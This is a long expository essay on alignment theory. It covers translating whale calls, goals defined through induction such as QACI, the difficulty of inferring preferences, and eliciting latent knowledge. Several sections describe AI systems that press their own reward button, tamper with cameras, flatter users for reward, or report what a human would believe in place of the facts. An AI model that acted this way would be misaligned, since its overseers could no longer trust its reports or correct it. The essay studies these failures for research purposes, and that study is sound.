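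They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both whale and English, and define a translator's error as the share of whale texts that it translates differently from her. The learner has m whale texts, x₁ to x_m, and a prior ρ that gives each English text a score for how plausible it is as a translation. It chooses the translator f that maximises the plausibility of all the translations together:

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(x_m))

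A language model can supply the plausibility scores. GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" a probability more than 1,000 times that of the same sentence with "father", so a translator that confused the two words would soon produce implausible text.

Earlier methods, including those that rotate one embedding space onto another, look for a match between two similar collections. This theory doesn't require whales and people to talk about the same things or to have similar grammar. It does make other assumptions:

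- The mermaid never gives two different whale texts the same translation.
- Her way of translating is among those the learner considers.
- The prior treats her translations as plausible, even when they concern things people rarely write about.
- Someone has already turned the whales' sounds into text.

The first assumption is doubtful for whales. Sperm whales perceive their surroundings by sonar, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that the mermaid might have to translate some calls as "(something about echolocation)". Many different calls could get this translation. Goldwasser and colleagues offer an extension for translators that lose information, but a reader of such a translation would still lack the whale's concept.

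They analyse two simplified models of language. In the first, each sentence states a relation between two things. Their example has three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea |

*Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". A *siarc* also eats *eog*, so *eog* should be salmon, and *bennog* is then herring. But without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the other Welsh sentences would fit salmon, herring and mysidacea (small crustaceans) just as well as sharks, salmon and herring.

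For languages of this kind with randomly generated facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error ≤ O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

Here n is the number of things that can be described in English, r is the number that the whales describe, and d is the average number of relations each thing has in English. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages express the same facts about the things they share, and close to 0 if the facts are almost unrelated. More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term represents ambiguities like the one about salmon, and only a richer language or more agreement reduces it. If α falls from 1 to 0.5, each thing needs four times as many relations to keep the first term the same.

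The second model has no grammar at all. It assumes that a random fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose a translator gets a fraction ε of the texts wrong. Each mistranslation has a chance α of being nonsense, so the chance that m texts reveal no nonsense is about e^(−αεm). To rule out all the bad translators among |Θ| candidates, the learner needs m to be large enough that |Θ| × e^(−αεm) is small. This leads to the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues prove:

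error = O( ln|Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|)) )

|T| is the number of different texts in the whales' language, so a language with few texts limits what the learner can achieve however many recordings it has. Suppose describing a translator takes a million bits, 10% of texts are nonsense, and the constant hidden in the O is 1. An error of 10% would then require about 69 million texts. A learner with correct translations to study would need about 7 million, so the lack of a dictionary multiplies the data by only ten.

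This is encouraging, but the bound limits only the amount of data needed, not the computing time. A million-bit description allows 2 to the power of a million translators, and finding the best one can be intractable, much as finding a password is for Bob. The assumption that nonsense is random also makes the problem easier. A translator that swapped "left" and "right" everywhere would often produce nonsense under this assumption, but hardly ever in real English. The theory therefore does little to rule out the kind of mistake that made Juba and Sudan give up on correct translation.

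### Sperm whales in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet translate sperm whale calls. Project CETI's *Listen to the whales* still refers to "a future where we might understand whales". Researchers have learned more about the form of the calls, which are rhythmic sequences of clicks known as codas, and about when the whales use them. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) reports that scientists have found codas that function like human vowels. Anyone who assumes the sounds are already text could miss this, because a transcript that recorded only the rhythm would leave the vowels out. If the differences between these vowels carry meaning, the whales' language is richer than its rhythms suggest, which should make it easier to translate.

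Whales in the eastern Caribbean also change their codas when ships are near. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Margherita Bassi, 2026) reports that several of them left shorter gaps between clicks and used one pattern more than another. The whales may be saying something different, or only trying to make themselves heard, as people do in a noisy room.

Simms (2026) reports in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world' appear to be evolving 2 different dialects* that thousands of recordings suggest the Mediterranean sperm whale population may be splitting into two groups with their own dialects. If the dialects differ enough, researchers will need a large collection of recordings for each.

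Researchers would also have no mermaid to mark their translations, so, like Bob, they would need their own way to check them. If a translator rendered a coda as "I am about to dive", they could watch whether the whale dived. But "I am hungry" and "follow me" might also precede most dives. To tell the three meanings apart, they would have to find whales that used the coda and then fed at the surface, or dived when no other whale was there to follow them.

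## Can data and induction define something that words cannot?

Whale researchers would use observations to check a proposed translation, but data could also serve as the definition itself. The speaker gives the listener data connected with a thing, plus a rule for finding the simplest hypothesis that reproduces the data. The listener then takes the thing to be whatever that hypothesis implies. For example, a speaker could send ten years of water levels from a harbour and define a number as the level that the shortest program that prints those readings would print next. A listener could then predict the next high tide without having words for "tide", "moon" or "harbour". Alignment researchers have tried to define much more complicated things this way, including a person and what a person wants.

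### A goal defined by a record of one person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, applied the idea to a person. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to find out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano's version has five steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about one person, including what they perceive and what they do.
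2. Let H be the simplest model that reproduces the record.
3. Let T be an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time.
4. Imagine H in a room with T, free to think for as long as necessary, and let U be the number that H finally gives as its answer.
5. Build an AI system that tries to make U as large as possible.

An AI system can affect U even though U is the result of a fixed calculation. H can use T to simulate the Earth, including the AI system, and then base U on how well the system behaves. To get a high U, the system has to behave in ways that H would approve of.

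None of these steps defines "good" or "harm". H should have the same concepts as the original person and can use them to judge the system. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly.

Christiano wrote in *formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), the post that announced the proposal, "You wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". But the goal was precise enough for people to make precise objections, and readers soon did. Someone who had to think about one question for a century might go mad, or give a wrong answer out of spite. They might use the computer to entertain themselves and never finish, or turn out to be selfish and tell the AI system to look after simulated people instead of us. Christiano replied to the first worry that the person could begin by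 creating pleasant surroundings and some company. But anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer in the room would realise that the situation was hypothetical, and he accepted that this might change their moral views.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about how to model a person are ethical decisions. Hunger, for instance, makes people less charitable but also helps them understand suffering, so a modeller has to decide whether to include it. Induction partly answers this objection, because the simplest model that reproduces the record must include hunger if hunger affected what the person did. But somebody still has to choose the person, the period to record and the imaginary room.

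### What the simplest model might be

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described several ways such a definition could go wrong. One is that the shortest way to reproduce a record of a person may be to describe the whole universe and then say where the person is. Suppose the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe take 10,000 bits to describe, and the person's location takes another 1,000. A separate model of one human brain, with all its memories, might take billions. The simplest hypothesis would then be the 11,000-bit one, which simulates the whole universe and locates the person in it.

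This program reproduces the record, but it contains no separate model of the person to move into an imaginary room. The definition could require a program that accepts new sights and sounds as input. But the shortest such program might use the input to search the universe for a place where someone actually saw and heard those things. Nobody on Earth has ever sat in a room with an unlimited computer, so we can't predict where the search would end.

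A model can also fit the whole record and be wrong outside it. Suppose a camera and a microphone record someone for a year. "What this person does" and "what this equipment picks up" fit the record equally well, but once somebody unplugs the equipment, the second predicts only silence. A longer record would help rule out models that get the person's brain slightly wrong, because they would soon make false predictions. But it wouldn't separate the person from the equipment, for the same reason that more button presses wouldn't separate "strawberry" from "anything that ends in a press of the button".

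### Replacing one file with another

In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Tamsin Leake accepts that the definition will have to refer to the whole universe. QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") comes from the alignment research group Orthogonal, and its definition searches the universe for a computer file instead of a person.

A computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random bits, and a person opens it immediately. If the file contained a readable question, the person would think about it and save an answer. The file actually contains only noise, but the plan uses the answer the person would have given if those bits had happened to spell out a question.

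Leake and Persson set this out mathematically. They consider all computable hypotheses about how the universe began and how it develops. Within each hypothesis, they look for two programs. The first, f, separates the state of the world into the file b and everything else, τ. The second, g, puts the world back together with a different file b′ in place of b. The programs must pass this test for every b′ of the same length as b:

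f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ)

In other words, if g puts in a new file, f must find that file and leave everything else as it was.

Leake illustrates the search with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules. Suppose the file is four bits, 1011, stored in a row of four cells as live, dead, live, live. The program f reads that row, and g can write 0110 there instead. Applying the rules to the altered grid then shows what would have followed.

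Four bits would not be enough to identify the right row. A program could read any other row and flip some of its cells to get 1011, and listing those cells would add only about four bits. For a random file of several gigabytes, the list would be as long as the file, and the simplicity prior would give that program almost no weight. The correct program only needs to describe how the computer stores data, and where and when to look. The file also has to be random, because a file of zeros would have a short description and might match many things.

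The definition then runs the altered world forward to get the person's answer. The first question is something like "return a good scoring of actions". If the person needs more time, they can write down their progress, which becomes the question for another interval. This repeats until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning they have finished. A thousand day-long intervals would provide almost three years of work, although the person would know about earlier intervals only from the file. The final answer is a mathematical formula that scores every possible action, and the AI system looks for an action with a high score.

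This avoids some of the trouble with the imaginary room. The altered world follows the same physics as the real one and at first differs only in the contents of one file. The person also works in an ordinary office for a short time. But they would know that a readable question could not plausibly have appeared by chance, so they too would suspect that their situation was hypothetical.

The interval takes place before anyone starts the AI system, so the system cannot influence the person, who also writes every question after the first. A system that could question a living person might manipulate them into giving answers that were easy to satisfy.

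The choice of a file matters for minds with different conceptual frameworks. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that defining "diamond" in terms of physics would be harder than this whole plan, because the definition would have to keep working if the listener changed how it represents the world. A string of bits has no borderline cases, and the search covers every computable way the world might store it. An AI system that thought in terms of quantum fields could look for the same file as one that thought in terms of atoms. We would not need to give either system a concept of goodness, because the person in the interval supplies it.

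### Planted matches

Anyone who obtains the file can copy it. In his 2011 post, Christiano warned that agents with much greater resources might simulate the experiment that defines a person and control its result. For QACI, a powerful AI system could later fill its surroundings with copies of the file, each next to a simulated person who gives an answer that serves the system's goals. Distant aliens could do the same. If most of the matches were fake, the definition would mainly refer to the fake answers.

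Leake and Persson therefore give each match a weight that depends on several factors. In simplified form:

weight = simplicity of f and g × closeness in time × shared past ÷ running time

"Closeness in time" selects the nearest moment at which the programs find the file, which favours the original over later copies. "Shared past" measures how much history the altered world has in common with the real one, so a program that changes much of the planet along with the file gets little weight. Dividing by the running time penalises programs that need a huge amount of computing to find a match.

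The definition also uses two large collections of observations, one from before the file existed and one from between the file's creation and the AI system's launch. The first collection, the file and the second collection must appear in that order. A copy of the file that the system makes after its launch comes too late to meet this requirement. The system could also copy both collections and arrange everything in the right order, but the preference for early matches would still count against those copies.

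Answers also need protection, because a search would find one as short as "yes" everywhere. The person therefore attaches a signature, a string of about two billion bits that a slow calculation produces from the question and the answer together. A string that long will not occur by accident, and the signature for one question doesn't fit another. But anyone who knows the question can do the calculation, including the AI system or one of the search programs. Leake and Persson want to rule this out but have not yet found a formal way to do so.

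These repairs reduce the threat from later forgeries, but they help less against a simulator who reproduces the Earth's history exactly, including the observations, and interferes only once the person starts to answer. For now, Leake and Persson rely on the observations being distinctive enough to pick out the right world, but nobody has proved that the genuine match would outweigh all the false ones.

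### A definition that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so no AI system could find H or run the search for the file. Christiano and Leake both reply that the system only has to make good guesses. Leake asks, for example, whether a certain teenager is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. A calculation from first principles would have to simulate the universe from its beginning to that teenager, but anyone who knows him can answer at once. Similarly, people can be fairly sure, without calculating U, that H would disapprove of torture, and Christiano expects that an AI system as capable as a person could too.

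A reader of *formalizing value extrapolation* tested this reply with a variation. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the person's brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the data but infeasible to turn back into it. The definition now begins with a search for the data that match the hash, then continues as before. Mathematically, U is the same number. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that U is low if the system tortures anyone, but a system that has only the definition can't learn anything about people from it.

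Christiano answered that the system could ask people, or borrow the models that people have of one another. The reader doubted that a system with no concept of torture would know what to ask. Although the data determine what U is, the system still has to discover from other evidence that the data came from a person, and then predict what that person would say. Leake and Persson's observations are partly meant to provide this evidence by helping the system work out where it is and how it is running.

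A system that couldn't yet guess well might also do damage while trying to find out. Another reader worried that it might use up the universe's resources to calculate U. Leake's answer is to keep the system isolated and have it stop after producing a single action. The plan therefore depends on both the isolation working and the definition being right.

### Can behaviour define what someone wants?

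Both proposals rely on what a person would say. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), showed that we cannot define people's goals more directly, by recording what they do and taking whatever goals the simplest explanation of their behaviour implies.

One model describes a person with a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so any pair of p and R with p(R) = π fits the evidence.

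Suppose someone chooses between salad and cake every day and always takes the cake. At least five explanations fit:

| How the person chooses | Value of salad | Value of cake | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest value | 0 | 1 | Bring cake |
| Takes whatever has the lowest value | 0 | −1 | Keep cake away |
| Takes cake regardless of value | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
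| Adds 1.5 for sweetness, then takes the highest total | 1 | 0 | Bring salad |
| Reverses the signs, adds 1.5 for sweetness, then takes the highest total | −1 | 0 | Keep salad away |

The fourth row describes a person who would be better off with salad but gives in to temptation. If that description is correct, a helper who believes any of the other rows will do the wrong thing.

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour anyway. More observation wouldn't help, since the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong combine this with an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes that policy's shortfall from the best policy at least half the worst possible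 shortfall.

It would be natural to expect simplicity to settle the matter, as it does between "green" and "grue" for a listener whose language has a word for "green". But any pair that fits must contain a full description of the behaviour, because running p on R produces it. And anyone who has a description of the behaviour can build the pair in the first row by adding two short instructions: give a value of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, then take whatever has the highest value. If c is the number of bits that each of these conversions adds at most, then:

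K(first-row pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

So the pairs in the first three rows are never much more complicated than the true one. Mindermann and Armstrong call all three "degenerate" because they are just the behaviour in another form. Under the first-row pair, a chess player who overlooks a checkmate wanted to overlook it.

The true pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far the person falls short of their own goals in each situation, which the behaviour alone doesn't reveal. For instance, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay more for goods if the digits are high. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this added 100,000 bits, the universal prior would favour the degenerate pairs by a factor of about 2^100,000.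 Reversing the signs in both the planner and the rewards takes only a few bits, so preferring simpler pairs would barely help distinguish a goal from its opposite.

The claim about the true pair is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support by pointing out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and that a person may change their mind after hearing an argument. If so, a description of someone's "real" goal also contains information about whoever is judging. The rest of the argument has a gap familiar from Goodman, because the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language could encode the true pair as the single symbol 0 and make every other pair very long, so the result holds only for languages in which the conversions are short.

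That gap is unlikely to help in practice, because someone would need to know the true pair to design such a language. Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some, since they often agree about what others want. One might be that a choice someone regrets was probably a mistake. Observation can't establish this assumption, because saying "I wish I'd had the salad" is also behaviour. On the first-row explanation, the person wanted the cake and then wanted to say that.

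The theorem doesn't directly affect QACI, which only has to predict what the person would write, not separate their goal from their mistakes. But a formula that someone writes after long thought is still behaviour, and Leake's plan assumes that the AI system should pursue it. That is also a normative assumption, though it is more plausible than assuming that every piece of cake someone eats is a considered choice.

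### Goals about strawberries and goals about appearances

Even if we could assume that people are perfectly rational, their behaviour would not show whether they care about things in the world or about what they observe. Suppose Alice values a real strawberry at 1 and a plastic one at 0. At a market stall she can't see which strawberries are real, so this is a latent variable in her model. She believes that 90% of the perfect-looking strawberries and 99% of the blemished ones are real, so she buys a blemished one.

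Now imagine someone who simply assigns a value of 0.90 to buying a perfect-looking strawberry and 0.99 to buying a blemished one. They would also buy the blemished one. The same rewriting works for any goal. Let o be everything the agent will observe, a everything it will do, and z the latent variables. If u is the agent's original utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome, we can define a new one that leaves out z:

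u′(o, a) = Σ P(z | o, a) × u(o, a, z)

The sum runs over all values of z, and the probabilities come from the agent's own model. Each plan has the same expected value under u′ as under u, because averaging over z first and then over the observations gives the same result as averaging over both together. The agent therefore makes the same choices in every situation, whichever goal it has.

This remains true if Alice investigates, for example by cutting the strawberry open, because what she finds is another observation, and u′ gives it the appropriate value. The second agent also would not take a drug that made plastic taste like fruit, because taking the drug is one of the actions in a, and Alice's model implies that a strawberry that tastes real after the drug may still be plastic.

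The difference appears when someone else adopts the goal. Suppose a helper knows that the stallholder has started selling plastic strawberries with painted blemishes. A helper with the goal u would buy a perfect-looking strawberry, but a helper with the goal u′ would bring Alice a plastic one, because u′ has her old beliefs built in and still gives blemished strawberries a value of 0.99. This is one form of the pointers problem in alignment research, the difficulty of saying what the variables in a person's goal refer to outside that person's model.

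Looking inside Alice's head might not show whether her goal is u′. An investigator could find a variable that tracks whether a strawberry is real, but an agent with the goal u′ might have the same variable, because it helps to predict what a strawberry will taste like. Alice could say that she wants a real one. But to take her at her word, the helper must assume that when people talk about strawberries they usually mean the fruit, and her behaviour can't establish that either.

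## How can a goal be misread when the examples seem clear?

A teacher can show a machine a strawberry and label it "yes", so the machine doesn't have to work out a goal from somebody's shopping. Yudkowsky argues that a good learner can still go wrong when each example looks clear, because it may learn about the person who produced the labels instead of about strawberries.

### Why the button predicts the labels better than the strawberry

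When the second helper in Yudkowsky's example labels a strawberry by pressing the button, the press comes at the end of a chain of causes:

strawberry on the pedestal → second helper sees it → second helper takes it for a strawberry → finger presses the button

The helpers mean the strawberry, but the machine receives only the button press. Usually the two coincide, but Yudkowsky imagines that the second helper slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. That label fits the concept "whatever makes the button go down" but not the concept "strawberry". The button concept also fits the ordinary cases, because strawberries make the button go down too. A concept from later in the chain between strawberry and button press can therefore predict the labels at least as well as one from earlier.

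Description length shows how much better the later concept does. Suppose that 1% of the labels are mistakes, and that a detailed model of the second helper predicts every one of them. A learner that uses "strawberry" has to record which labels are exceptions, at an average cost per label of:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

The model of the helper avoids this cost but takes longer to describe. If it takes 5,000 bits more than "strawberry", the totals compare as follows:

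| Labels | Cost of recording the mistakes | Shorter description overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 81 bits | "Strawberry", by about 4,920 bits |
| 62,000 | about 5,010 bits | Roughly equal |
| 100,000 | about 8,080 bits | Model of the helper, by about 3,080 bits |

More data therefore favours the wrong concept. In the dalmatian case, a few more examples could overcome an unhelpful prior, but here more examples overcome a prior that favours the right concept.

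The argument requires predictable mistakes. If the helper's finger slipped at random, the slips would add the same length to both descriptions, and "strawberry" would keep its advantage. Careful labelling only delays the problem. With one predictable mistake in 10,000 labels, the two descriptions would be equally long after about 3.4 million labels.

A more capable learner reaches that point sooner. The 5,000 bits describe the helper to a machine that knows little about people. A machine that already has a good model of people might need only 50 bits to refer to the helper, and about 620 labels would then be enough. Yudkowsky warns that a machine might learn "strawberry" correctly during development and switch to the wrong concept later, once it understands the helper's psychology.

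### Remedies that weaken as the learner improves

One remedy is to make the machine cautious. If the helpers bought every strawberry in training from one supermarket, a cautious machine would buy the same brand there. That rules out plastic strawberries, but also most of the new things people might want a machine to do.

The machine could also find out which concept the helpers meant, but it would have to describe the doubtful case to them and ask about it before acting, because its own experiments would mislead it. If it pressed the button itself while the pedestal was empty, the label would come back positive, which would support "button press" over "strawberry". A plastic strawberry that fooled the helper would give a similar result. A machine too weak to reach the button or build a convincing fake can learn a good deal from experiments, but a stronger one interferes with the signal that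 was supposed to correct it.

Programmers could instead forbid the machine to use its model of the helper when it learns what a strawberry is. But the machine may then find complicated properties of the object itself, such as being red and glossy to exactly the degree that convinces a tired person. Those properties implicitly contain a model of the helper. Yudkowsky suggests limiting the concept's complexity once the machine has learned it well enough, which would leave less room for such properties. He thinks the problem may be manageable but worries that a much more capable learner would find a way around any such rule.

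However, real learners don't always copy their teachers' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained large language models to imitate the labels of smaller ones, and larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors. One possible reason comes from a simple mathematical model in Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), where a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and get the hard ones from its own earlier training.

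These results are compatible with the bit counts. The students had relatively few labels, and they already knew a lot about the subject, so they probably needed few bits to describe the true concept and many to describe the teacher's errors. Early tests in the same work suggest that students correct fewer errors when the errors are easy to imitate.

Some errors are easy to imitate. If raters reward a model for agreeing with them, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that fits many of the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the evaluator in each training example, flaws included, and then asking the trained model for answers that would suit an ideal evaluator. In one test, a model judged whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, and it often earned a reward for accepting a wrong answer. Each training prompt stated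 how easily the evaluator was swayed. When later prompts described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never seen in training, the model wrongly agreed with the user 22% of the time, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit.

Results varied widely around the average. The method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. In a second test, models learned from politically slanted articles. The descriptions raised the share of even-handed answers from 50% to 65%, but a model that had never seen the slanted articles reached 82%. The method also requires somebody to know how the evaluator goes wrong. A teacher who has never heard of plastic strawberries can't warn the machine that the helper might mistake one for a real one.

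### Reporting the facts or reporting what a person would believe

A machine that can distinguish plastic from fruit could tell people which one an object is, if they can train it to answer honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that this training involves the same choice between an earlier and a later link in the chain.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. People watch the forecast videos and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the theft in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which reads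 the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and puts the result into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault.
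- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the difference exact. If Y is the fact in question, the two answers are, in simplified form:

honest answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the system observes)

simulated answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

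Suppose the camera shows a diamond, and on 99% of such nights the diamond is really there. Tonight the system has also detected a screen in front of the lens, which lowers the probability to 1%. The honest answer is "no", but the simulated answer is "yes".

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this kind of training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, then any system that does as well as possible on the training objective must give the simulated answer. This is the strawberry argument for a learner with unlimited ability. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the training may still produce a simulator, because both kinds of system get a perfect training score.

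The second result applies to methods that treat equally successful systems the same, so it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internals or favour some internal designs over others. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might favour the translator and, for each one, look for a case in which it fails.

| What to penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it can fail |
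|---|---|---|
| Long programs | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | The translator grows as the predictor becomes more complicated, but the simulator stays the same size |
| Use of the predictor's last results | A simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may know what people will believe before it knows what will happen |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
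| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could detect it | A simulator can learn to pass the consistency checks |

The first row shows most clearly why a better system can make the problem worse. Suppose a simulator takes a billion bits. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a translator might take a million bits, so the penalty would favour the translator. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, the translator might take ten billion bits, and the same penalty would favour the simulator.

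An example of the second row is a thief who first makes the camera show a diamond permanently, then decides whether to go through with the theft. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that gains from answering early could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

Better training data has limits too. Somebody who plans a fake break-in knows more about it than somebody who watches the video, so planners could supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could find, and the planner uses one that an observer overlooks. The observer sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all hundred would pass every test that people could devise, and still miss a trick that relied on undiscovered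 physics.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the simplest simulator, but differing answers show only that the reporter is sensitive to something off camera, which may not be the diamond.

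The problem may still be solvable. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method would work even in the worst case. The impossibility results assume that people and the system have the same set of variables, so that "the diamond" refers to something definite in both models. Christiano and colleagues think the hardest cases may be those where this assumption fails. For example, the model that makes the best predictions might contain no variable for a diamond.

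### Goals stated in the terms of an old model

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth generalises the problem with Alice's strawberries. People value latent variables in their own models, such as whether a stranger is happy, and these may not correspond to any variables in the world or in another agent's model. Since a person's behaviour doesn't determine which variables correspond, if any, an AI system might ask the person directly, but that has problems too.

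Suppose the system shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the person never thinks about. The person ranks that world low if a few pictures show mass graves on the news, but if the pictures don't show the genocide, ranks it as highly as an otherwise identical world without one. The system may infer that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as someone from the Middle Ages could hardly give a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

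The system then has to plan with either the person's model, which includes the person's mistakes about the world, or its own model, which may not define the terms the person used to state the goal.

An agent can have the same trouble with its own goals when it learns something new. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. It gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the agent understands as the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, its goal no longer clearly applies to anything in its model.

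De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model into the old one. For each state s of the new model, a map φ gives a probability for each state t of the old one. If U is the original utility function, the new one is:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for two maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let each model substitute for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

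He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at either end, but the positions in between look alike. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search produced this map:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
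| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old right-hand end corresponds to the new one, so the agent goes to position 5, as most people would expect.

The map leaves out information that can matter for a slightly different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in position 3 of the original four. The third row of the table gives its new utilities, and the agent goes to position 4. That is correct if it wanted to be next to the right-hand end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left. These were the same place in the old corridor, so nobody had to say which they meant. The answer depends on why somebody chose position 3, which can't be worked out from the structure of the two models.

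De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. It also always produces an answer, because the probabilities in each column add up to one. Every state of the new model therefore has to correspond to something in the old one, even if the old model described things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

### An agent that wants diamonds

Diamond seems much easier to define as a goal than happiness, since a diamond is just carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* discusses how to build an agent with unlimited computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations. Each program predicts what the agent's webcam will show, but there is no general way to look inside an arbitrary program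 and count the diamonds.

The programmers could restrict the agent to models made of atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have done, and have it count the carbon atoms with the right bonds. The agent would then meet evidence of quantum physics, which none of its models describes directly. The simplest explanation left would be that it is inside a simulation, run by a gigantic computer made of classical atoms that calculates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation and would place no value on diamonds here.

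People, by contrast, would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and go on wanting diamonds. *Ontology identification problem* calls this step utility rebinding and notes that nobody has a formula for it. A realistic machine might need such a formula long before it discovered new physics, for example when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Rebinding can also force a choice that the original goal never addressed. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons has no existing preference about whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Similarly, someone who values people as whole beings and then learns that minds have parts has to decide how much to value a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts but not others.

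The agent could ask its programmers about carbon-14. But if it identifies programmers as things made of carbon atoms, the new physics may leave it unable to find them.

A reader of the article objected that this difficulty arises only because the goal is written directly into a hand-made model, and that the machine could relearn what "programmer" refers to under the new physics by whatever process it first learned it. This is a good objection, since few people expect to build advanced AI by hand-coding a list of atoms. But a definition that survives a change of model has to depend on something that doesn't change, most obviously what the machine perceives. De Blanc points out that an agent with a goal about its own perceptions never has an ontological crisis. Such an agent can also satisfy its goal by tampering with its webcam, however, which is the same problem as the plastic strawberry.

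### What to do about ghosts and souls

Some human concepts correspond to nothing real. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what an AI system should do if someone wants ghosts to be happy but there are no ghosts. One reader saw no difficulty, because a person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy without believing in ghosts. Demski replied with a harder case, in which someone justifies almost everything they do as pleasing their ancestors, who they think are still around. If the ancestors are gone, most of that person's goals lose their basis.

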